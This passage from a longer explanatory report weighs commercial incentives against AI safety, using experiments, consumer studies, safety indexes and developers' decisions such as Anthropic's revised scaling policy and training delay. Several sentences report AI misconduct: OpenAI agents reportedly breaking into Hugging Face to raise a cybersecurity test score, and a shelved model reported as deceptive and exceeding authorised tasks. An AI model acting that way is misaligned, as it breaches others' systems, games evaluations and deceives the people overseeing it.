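After their main hypotheses were rejected, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who had just moved safely, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one. But in the kind of model they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

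The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just moved safely, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression omits the player's first-round move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just moved unsafely while their rival moved safely, the estimated effect is reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to move unsafely again.

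The rules also gave players who were behind a special reason to gamble. Only winners could suffer a setback, so players in second place risked nothing unless the gamble made them the winner, whereas a real company in second place can still cause a disaster.

Exploratory findings like these are weaker evidence than a successful prediction because researchers can look at many patterns and report the striking ones. At the usual significance threshold, someone who tests twenty unrelated patterns should expect about one positive result by luck, even if none of the patterns is real. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the copying result (p = 0.001 in the main analysis), but it could easily explain the result on falling behind.

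Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their regressions can't show that one move caused the next, because each move depended on everything both players had done before. A follow-up experiment could settle this by pairing volunteers with a computer that makes safe and unsafe moves at random.

### What volunteers can tell us about companies

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show whether competition made people play less safely. Harm also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas the central complaint against AI developers is that their risks fall on other people. Players might be more careful if an unsafe move could also hurt a stranger, or less careful if it could hurt a stranger but not themselves.

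The players also decided alone, within two minutes, with a £2 prize at stake. A company has directors, lawyers and engineers who can object, and it may have months to decide. But a chief executive who hears that a rival is about to release a model is also under pressure, and the company could make that pressure worse by tying pay to growth.

Copying is the finding most likely to carry over, because other researchers have found similar behaviour in many repeated games. It matters for the economic models of AI races, since some of them assume that a rival ignores a company's restraint and others depend on the rival responding to it. If executives behave like these players, one developer's caution would make its rivals somewhat more careful, and one developer's haste would spread. (Han received funding for the research from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development.)

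### What buyers say they would pay

Customers might pay part of the premium that a careful lab needed in the two-lab example. Researchers often measure how much customers value a feature with a conjoint study, also called a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in several ways at once. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that people pick the option that is worth most to them, so a long enough series of choices reveals how much weight they give to each feature.

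Suppose an AI assistant's value to a buyer is

V = af − cp,

where f is 1 if the plan has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, p is the monthly price, and a and c are the weights of the feature and of each dollar. The probability that the buyer picks plan A over plan B is then

1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)),

which is 50% when the plans are equally good and rises towards 100% as A gets better. The researcher looks for the values of a and c that best fit the choices people made. The feature is worth a/c dollars, because a price rise of that size exactly cancels its benefit. If a is 0.56 and c is 0.05, for instance, the willingness to pay is $11.20 a month.

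In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between personal AI assistants that differed in price, energy use and whether they could explain their decisions. People valued explanations, but a small extra cost was enough to cancel the appeal. They hardly cared about energy use.

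A comparable study of 833 Japanese adults gave similar results. According to Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024), transparency had the largest effect on which assistant people chose, and performance mattered more to them than energy use. The university announced in its headline that consumers value transparency over performance, but Tomohiro Ioku, who led the research, also described transparency as a secondary concern for many consumers, with cost remaining a strong factor. Such rankings depend on the options offered. Price, for example, can look much less important when the plans differ by one dollar than when they differ by fifty.

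*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports an experiment with hypothetical subscriptions. Each participant made six choices, each time picking one of two plans or neither. On average, people would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored content in answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of the model's training data. The most worried users would pay more than $15 to avoid human review. Even so, participants gave price as the main reason for 38% of their choices.

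These amounts are large enough to interest a company, but all three features, like explanations, protect the person who pays. Energy use is the only feature in these studies that mostly harms other people, and buyers gave it little weight in Germany and less weight than performance in Japan. This fits Trout's warning that customers pay mainly to protect themselves. The evidence about AI safety is still indirect, because no participant could choose an assistant that was harder for criminals to use against strangers.

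### Labels for trustworthy AI

A company can use a certification label, like those on organic food, to show buyers that it is careful. In an experiment reported in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), 302 Swiss adults read about AI systems for uses such as medical diagnosis, hiring and music recommendations. They rated each system, learned about a real label for digital services and then rated each system again with the label.

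For high-stakes uses, average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100, and willingness to use the system rose from 53 to 61. The gains for low-stakes uses were smaller, about 7 and 5 points. But the study had no comparison group that gave two ratings without seeing a label. Participants could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find, and some may have raised their second rating for that reason.

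The label seemed to reassure people about more than it covered. Of the 302 participants, 81% preferred an AI system with the label, but only 55% agreed that it dealt with their concerns. In separate interviews, only two of 12 people thought the label's "fair user interaction" criterion meant what they had expected. Some also pointed out that the label did not show how often the AI system was right, and worried that the label could lead to blind trust.

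de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by showing the label to some people and not to others, at random. They ran three experiments, mostly about an imaginary system called MyJob that decides which job applicants get an interview. In the second experiment, with 232 people whom they had found through social media and personal messages, a simple label raised the intention to use MyJob by 2.2 points on a seven-point scale. The third used 846 people chosen to match the British population by age, sex and ethnicity, and added a low-stakes system for recommending music. Intention to use the labelled system averaged 4.0, against 3.4 without the label. That is still a clear effect, but far smaller than in the second experiment.

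The third experiment also tested how a label affects competitors. Each participant rated two systems. When one carried a label, people were less willing to use the other, rating it 3.0 on average compared with 3.3 when neither had a label. A labelled company may therefore gain partly by making its rivals look worse, like the company with the safety badge in the invented example of private and social returns. The effect could be weaker in real life, because de Almeida and colleagues told participants that the other system had no label, while shoppers may not notice that one is missing.

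In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with labels for low, medium or high data security and privacy. The better the label was compared with the alternative, the larger the price rise people said they would accept. They trusted a product without a label about as much as one with a medium rating. A company with poor security would therefore do better to show no label, unless the law required one.

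In all these studies, the label changed people's opinion of an AI system that did not exist. The results show that a label can help sell a product, but it would have worked equally well on a dangerous one. Its value to the public depends on whether the organisation that awards it checks the products.

Buyers seem to care who certifies an AI system, but their preferences give companies little reason to hire a commercial auditor. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch asked each of 404 people in Britain to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they approved of a single type of certifier for AI systems in health, policing, finance and social services.

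| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-profit organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

The government received significantly higher approval as a certifier than a commercial auditor or the company itself, though not significantly higher than a non-profit organisation. Its advantage came from health and public safety, and approval did not differ clearly between certifiers in finance or social services. Approval of a commercial auditor and of a company that certifies itself differed by only 0.02. This is awkward for the auditing business, because if customers can't tell the two apart, or don't care, a company can get the same approval by certifying itself. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that many participants did not understand the difference, although all of them had read an explanation of how certification works.

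### Why stated choices exceed real ones

People who say they would pay an extra $11.20 a month may want to seem concerned about privacy, or they may not think about what else they could buy. The experiment also tells them about the feature, while many subscribers to a real chatbot never find out whether its developer's staff can read their conversations.

Economists have measured the gap for other goods by comparing hypothetical payments with real ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies and found that hypothetical payments were a median of 1.35 times the real ones, with a much larger gap in some studies. At the median ratio, $11.20 would become about $8.30, though this is only a rough guide because the studies covered other products.

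The gap between what people say and what they do can be even wider with personal data. In *The Privacy Paradox*, Norberg, Horne and Horne (2007) asked people which personal details they would disclose and later had someone ask them for the same details. People disclosed considerably more than they had said they would. A customer who tells a researcher that privacy is worth paying for may therefore still accept the default settings at home.

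Researchers have begun to attach real consequences to participants' choices in chatbot experiments. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI assistants and then bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers picked one assistant at random. Anyone whose bid at least matched the cost of providing that subscription could buy it at cost, and the others got nothing.

Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the subscription is worth to them. Suppose it is worth £5 to someone who doesn't know what it costs to provide. If the cost is £4, they get it for £4 by bidding £5 but miss out by bidding £3. If the cost is £6, a bid of £7 means paying £6 for something worth £5 to them. *PRISM-X* used the method to compare personalised assistants, but it would work just as well for two models that differ only in their safety.

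*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) comes closer to that test. Participants used an AI recommendation service that could leak their data, then bid for a privacy label that would remove the danger in the next round by revealing which systems had poor security. As in *PRISM-X*, the researchers explained that it was best to bid honestly. But the label again protected only the person who bought it.

In *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), Swiss residents asked a working chatbot two or three questions about forthcoming ballot initiatives and then decided whether to donate their data. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the use of the data and how much control they had over it. Although the chatbot was real, the donation was simulated, so the experiment measured willingness to donate rather than actual donations.

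None of these studies randomly offered some subscribers a safer version of a chatbot at a higher price and counted how many bought it, though a developer could easily run such an experiment. The closest real-world case is the rise in downloads of Anthropic's app after its dispute with the Pentagon, but that was not a randomized experiment.

### Job advertisements

Researchers have better evidence on workers than on buyers, because they have run experiments in which people applied for real jobs. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two, run on Elance and Amazon Mechanical Turk, websites where people find short jobs. Burbano told some randomly chosen workers about the employer's social responsibility and compared the pay they required with the pay other workers required for the same job.

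Workers who received the message were willing to work for less, and the best performers gave up the most. This matters because an employer gains little from lower wages if only the weakest candidates accept them. However, some workers may have had a practical motive. Someone who has never met an employer could reasonably take its generosity as a sign that it will pay on time and treat people fairly. A well-known researcher with offers from several AI companies can find that out in other ways.

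For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a company and hired people for data entry. They varied the pay and whether they described the work as socially oriented. The social description attracted 25% more applicants, about the same increase as a 36% pay rise would bring. It also attracted people who got more done and made fewer mistakes. High pay and a social purpose had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, so an employer that relied on its good name to justify low wages would lose part of the benefit.

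A good cause can also make people behave worse. List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 3,000 workers online and told some about the employer's charitable giving. Those workers were more likely to neglect the task they had accepted. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to misbehave elsewhere.

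None of these employers was an AI developer. The jobs were short, routine and poorly paid, and the employer's good works did not interfere with the task. At a frontier developer, safety work can delay the product that gives employees' shares their value. A researcher choosing between two developers may also care more about colleagues and access to computing power than about either company's principles. The 36% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much a reputation for safety would save a developer in salaries. Because so few people can do the work, a developer also needs particular candidates to accept its offers more than it needs a larger number of applications.

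A developer could repeat the experiment by mentioning its safety work in a random half of its messages to candidates and comparing how many replied, accepted an offer and stayed. Even a strong effect would need careful interpretation, because the applicants in these experiments responded to a few sentences they could do little to check, and a company with no safety programme could send the same ones.

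## What developers have done when safety and speed conflicted

The public record is better evidence of what a company does when a safety test threatens its launch date than the behavior of volunteers racing for £2. But the record has large gaps, because developers seldom publish what they spend on safety. One of the few figures comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that the company did not disclose its safety spending in the prospectus for its share sale and described the returns on that spending as unclear.

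The 6% doesn't show whether Anthropic spends too little on safety. Some safety work needs many people and few chips, and the right amount to spend depends on how much harm another dollar would prevent, which nobody has measured. But according to the prospectus, safety competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds, and Anthropic's revenue depends on releasing new models in a "continuous and overlapping cadence".

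Most other evidence comes from individual decisions, such as cutting a test short or holding a model back. Every frontier developer is constantly under commercial pressure, so the pressure alone can't explain why a company was careless in one month and careful in another. Pressure is more likely to be the cause of carelessness if the company set a launch date first and fitted the safety work around it.

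### Shorter tests and late documents

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* reported that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. The company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners but conceded that the launch was stressful for staff.

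*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3, a later model. One GPT-4 tester said that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests.

The GPT-4o case is the better evidence of commercial pressure, because the launch date was set before the testing. The later reduction in testing time could be partly a gain in efficiency. A computer can repeat a known test in hours, but people need time to find dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Testing time is also an imperfect measure of care, since running the same tests for longer would not have caught GPT-4o's later sycophancy, which none of them measured.

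Developers usually describe their safety tests in a document called a model card or system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later, explaining that the early version was experimental. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks to publish a card. Google said it had done the tests, and a missing card doesn't prove that a company skipped them, but outsiders had no results to check while the public was already using the models. Haste explains why the companies didn't wait for the documents, but rivals under the same pressure usually had theirs ready on release day, so managers' priorities must matter too.

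### What company researchers publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for risks neglected in developers' published research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to the risks of products in use, such as "clinician", "phishing", "hallucinations" and "addictive".

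The companies' safety research was mostly about training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4% of company papers contained terms for risks that arise once models are in use. Six papers dealt with behaviour such as flattery or persuasion, and none dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although people had already sued over such harms.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. A developer has the best data on how its products hurt people, but publishing the data could drive away customers or help someone sue. The totals don't support this explanation very well. Universities have no chatbot to protect, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same risks. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, 16% against 12%.

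The separate topics fit the commercial explanation better. These rates are calculated from the study's paper counts, which divide credit for joint papers among the institutions involved.

| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
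| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |

Relative to their output, companies published twice as much as universities on errors that annoy paying customers, and about a third as much on misinformation and phishing, which mostly hurt other people. The gap between private and social returns would produce this pattern. However, the company figures are based on 24 papers about accuracy and eight about misinformation, and there are other explanations. For example, universities have medical schools, and only 26% of the medical papers were about safety.

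Strauss and colleagues also name a cause that has little to do with money. Many researchers at these companies worry most about human extinction, so they study the model itself instead of the products people build on it. Because this is a disagreement about which risks matter, these researchers might choose the same topics at a charity.

A company can also fix a fault without writing a paper about it, so the study measures how much the public learns, which may be a poor guide to how much a company spends on safety. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If so, commercial pressure is reducing one of the benefits that safety work has for people outside the company.

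### Grading companies on their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and research. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked 16 companies against them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using only what the companies disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

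A zero could mean that a company guards its weights badly, or that it guards them well but says nothing because describing the defences might help a thief. The study can't distinguish between these cases, and the difference matters more for security than for most other promises.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than promises. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts used public information and companies' survey answers to grade nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. No company got an A in any area. The table compares the leaders' overall scores from July 2026, as listed in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety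 Index* (2026), with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |

All three scores rose. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that these companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, the promises that would cost them most.

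xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. None of the three had answered the survey, and Alibaba was the only other company that NDTV lists as not responding. Silence may be a sign of carelessness, but it also leaves reviewers with less to give credit for. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach, which is to release models that anyone can download and modify.

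Reviewers who depend on documents and survey answers can't see whether a test got enough time or whether a manager overruled its result. The public learned about the one-week test of GPT-4o because employees talked to a newspaper. A company can also improve its grade by writing better documents without changing its products. That would partly defeat the purpose of the index, since the Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes visible grades will pressure companies to behave better.

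The three companies that rank highest in the index are also among the leaders in AI development, which doesn't fit the idea that the fastest companies are the most careless. This could be another case of reverse causation, and rich companies can also spare people to fill in surveys.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards ready. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection for the model's weights.

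The approach seems to have affected at least one launch. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned chief executive Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says that rivals were rushing out models at the time and that Amodei was closing an investment round valuing the company at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests anyway. After almost a week, the team decided the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The company put safety first under strong commercial pressure, but doing so delayed the launch by only a few days.

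In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, without defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 text. It later added that the current policy specified which capabilities would require ASL-4. However, the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had promised in 2023.

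The larger change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund compare the old and new texts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the old text, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough. The new text leaves out the sentence containing that commitment.

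| Question | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the safeguards aren't ready? | Anthropic pauses training and release | No promise to pause |
| Who should protect weights against spies working for governments? | Anthropic, once its models are capable enough | The whole industry, as a recommendation |
| How far ahead does the policy specify safeguards? | Two levels | One level |
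| What if rivals are less careful? | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic starts lower, and does more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| What does Anthropic publish? | Reports on individual models | Those, plus a report on overall risk every three to six months and a list of non-binding goals |

Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had. It promised to keep at least ASL-3 protection for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable.

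Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the 2023 version let the company loosen its own limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to apply whenever any developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. When several companies are racing, that is likely to happen eventually, so Anthropic could probably have gone ahead without breaking its promise.

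In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, yet passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in as the danger grew, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company may be unable to put some of the safeguards for later models in place alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which says that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security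 agencies.

In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report another reason. Under the old rules, the company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Critics object to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause for several reasons. If it had broken the promise by releasing a dangerous model, it would have faced a scandal and perhaps regulators. Publishing a report that the risk is too high, with a justification for releasing anyway, is unlikely to cause the same alarm. A real pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic meant its warnings. Some people feel misled because the company let them believe the promise was binding, and other developers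 may now find it easier to drop theirs. Williams and Freund also argue that if competition is the problem, by Anthropic's own logic it must push harder for regulation, and that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later came round to it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause. In their view, it could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its model added little risk even when that wasn't true. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

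Competition was at least part of the cause, since Anthropic itself gives it as a reason. The company says it feared losing its influence on safety. A company that cared only about revenue would have made the same change and could have given the same explanation, so neither the decision nor the explanation shows which motive Anthropic had. The ambiguous tests were a separate cause, and would have made the rules hard to apply even for a company with no rivals. Anthropic also changed the policy before the promise to pause had become very expensive to keep, so there is no way to know what it would have done if a pause had meant giving up a year's sales.

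If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened similar promises, a problem specific to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. All four companies faced competition and a less demanding federal government, and they may have copied one another, as players did in the race experiment.

### The models that companies held back

In the same year, developers also made their biggest sacrifices for safety so far. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most powerful model, only to a small group of trusted organisations, because criminals could have used it to find weaknesses in software. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei's later estimate that holding the model back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That was a serious loss if a lead is worth as much as it is in the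 race models.

However, the estimate is Amodei's own, and Anthropic had other reasons for caution. It could have faced lawsuits and angry governments if criminals had used Mythos to break into banks. The restriction also gave customers a reason to think the model was extraordinary. Nor did Anthropic fully control the timetable. According to NDTV, by 12 June the American government had barred it from releasing Mythos to foreigners on national security grounds, and it lifted the ban on 30 June.

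In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This pause is weaker evidence of good intentions than one that nobody was demanding, because the company also had to find out what had happened and limit the damage.

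On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed newspaper reports that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

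This is a clear case of a developer giving up a launch date after a bad test result. But an assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the decision may have paid for itself by protecting customers, like the tests for bad advice in the invented example of private and social returns. The gap in OpenAI's product line was also short, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to people who didn't use it, and Mythos comes closer to that.

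### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei also said that no incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

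The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run to achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in their model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Staff can keep finding better methods and use them when the run begins, which makes up for most of the lost time.

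Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This attracted less attention, but Lifland expects it to matter more. If the company kept to the rule the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found even this delay hopelessly short and compared it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

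These estimates rest on a model of future AI progress that nobody can test yet, but their direction seems right. They also separate a delay's harm to the company from its benefit to everyone else, which are easy to confuse. Anthropic could lose customers over a six-week delay if its next model arrives after a rival's, and the world might still gain only days more to prepare.

Outsiders can't verify that the delay took place. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. However, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes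 the company postponed something.

The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress compared with its rivals. Investors don't seem to have been worried, as the shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is poor evidence that caution pays, because the delay was already public and index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close. Anthropic kept its current products on schedule, releasing new models on 22 September and 9 November.

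*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, partly agrees, saying that the company sometimes makes a real short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. thezvi's earlier post, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its AI. The delay goes a little further than that reading suggests, but it is small enough to be consistent with a company that wants to slow down and believes it would lose too much by doing so.

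Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that earlier, temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the world needs all the leading companies to slow down predictably and in a way outsiders can verify. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

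Companies that try to agree among themselves to slow development may break the law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay in favour of a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

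Antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers then usually pay more or get less. In the two-lab example, an agreement to be careful would benefit both labs and protect outsiders. A cartel would also raise both labs' profits, so a court couldn't use higher profits to tell the two apart. Similar public statements don't prove an agreement either, because four chief executives who read the same alarming test results could each decide to call for a slowdown without consulting the others.

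Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The legal risk is real, but a company that would rather not slow down can also use it as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell when that is happening.

A developer that delays a model on its own avoids this danger, because an agreement needs at least two parties. But delaying alone also achieves much less than a limit that binds every company, as Gan's model of three labs illustrates.

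## Surveys and company data on responsibility and profit

When a developer delays a model, outsiders can see roughly what it gave up but not whether it gained anything in return. There are also too few frontier developers to compare careful and careless ones statistically. But thousands of other companies use AI, and consultants and academics have studied whether the responsible ones do better.

### EY's 34%

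EY, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries in the summer of 2025. All had some responsibility for AI at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Executives whose companies monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely than the others to report better revenue growth, and 65% more likely to report greater savings (EY, 2025). In an article on the same survey, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, EY called responsible AI "a performance lever" and wrote that the data proved it. EY has a financial interest in this conclusion because it advises companies on AI governance and assesses their AI systems.

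The 34% is a ratio between two percentages that EY's press release doesn't give. Across the whole sample, 54% of executives reported improved revenue growth. If half the companies monitored their AI, the ratio would imply about 62% among those that did and 46% among the rest. In a sample of this size, a 16-point gap is too large to be chance, even if EY picked it from dozens of comparisons. But the gap could exist even if monitoring did nothing for revenue.

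Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 companies are well run and 500 are badly run. Of the well-run companies, 80% monitor their AI and 67% grow. Of the badly run ones, 20% monitor their AI and 41% grow. Suppose also that monitoring itself has no effect on growth.

| | Companies that monitor | How many of them grow | Companies that don't monitor | How many of them grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
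| Well run | 400 | 268 (67%) | 100 | 67 (67%) |
| Badly run | 100 | 41 (41%) | 400 | 164 (41%) |
| All | 500 | 309 (62%) | 500 | 231 (46%) |

In this example, companies that monitor are 34% more likely to grow, and 54% of all companies grow, as in EY's survey. But a badly run company would gain nothing by buying a monitoring system. Good management is a confounder, meaning it causes both monitoring and growth and so creates a link between them.

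A researcher who knew which companies were well run could compare them only with each other, do the same for the rest, and the gap would disappear. But researchers have only rough indicators, such as last year's profit. If the indicator put a random fifth of the companies in the wrong group, then within each group those that monitored would still look 11 points more likely to grow. Statistical controls therefore reduce this kind of error but don't remove it, and EY doesn't mention using any.

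Growth might also lead to monitoring, since a growing company can more easily pay for it. EY itself wrote of a "symbiotic relationship". Its figures for Singapore don't fit the pattern well. Companies there were more likely than the global average to have procedures for AI agents that behave unexpectedly (87% against 80%), but only 37% of their executives reported revenue growth.

### When one person answers both questions

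Each executive in the survey described both the company's safeguards and its results. Some people give favorable answers to every question, and this alone can produce a link between safeguards and results. Suppose half the respondents say yes to any flattering question 70% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, whatever the truth. Those who claim to monitor their AI will then be 18% more likely to claim revenue growth than those who don't. Executives in charge of AI also have a motive to report good news about both, because they are assessing their own work.

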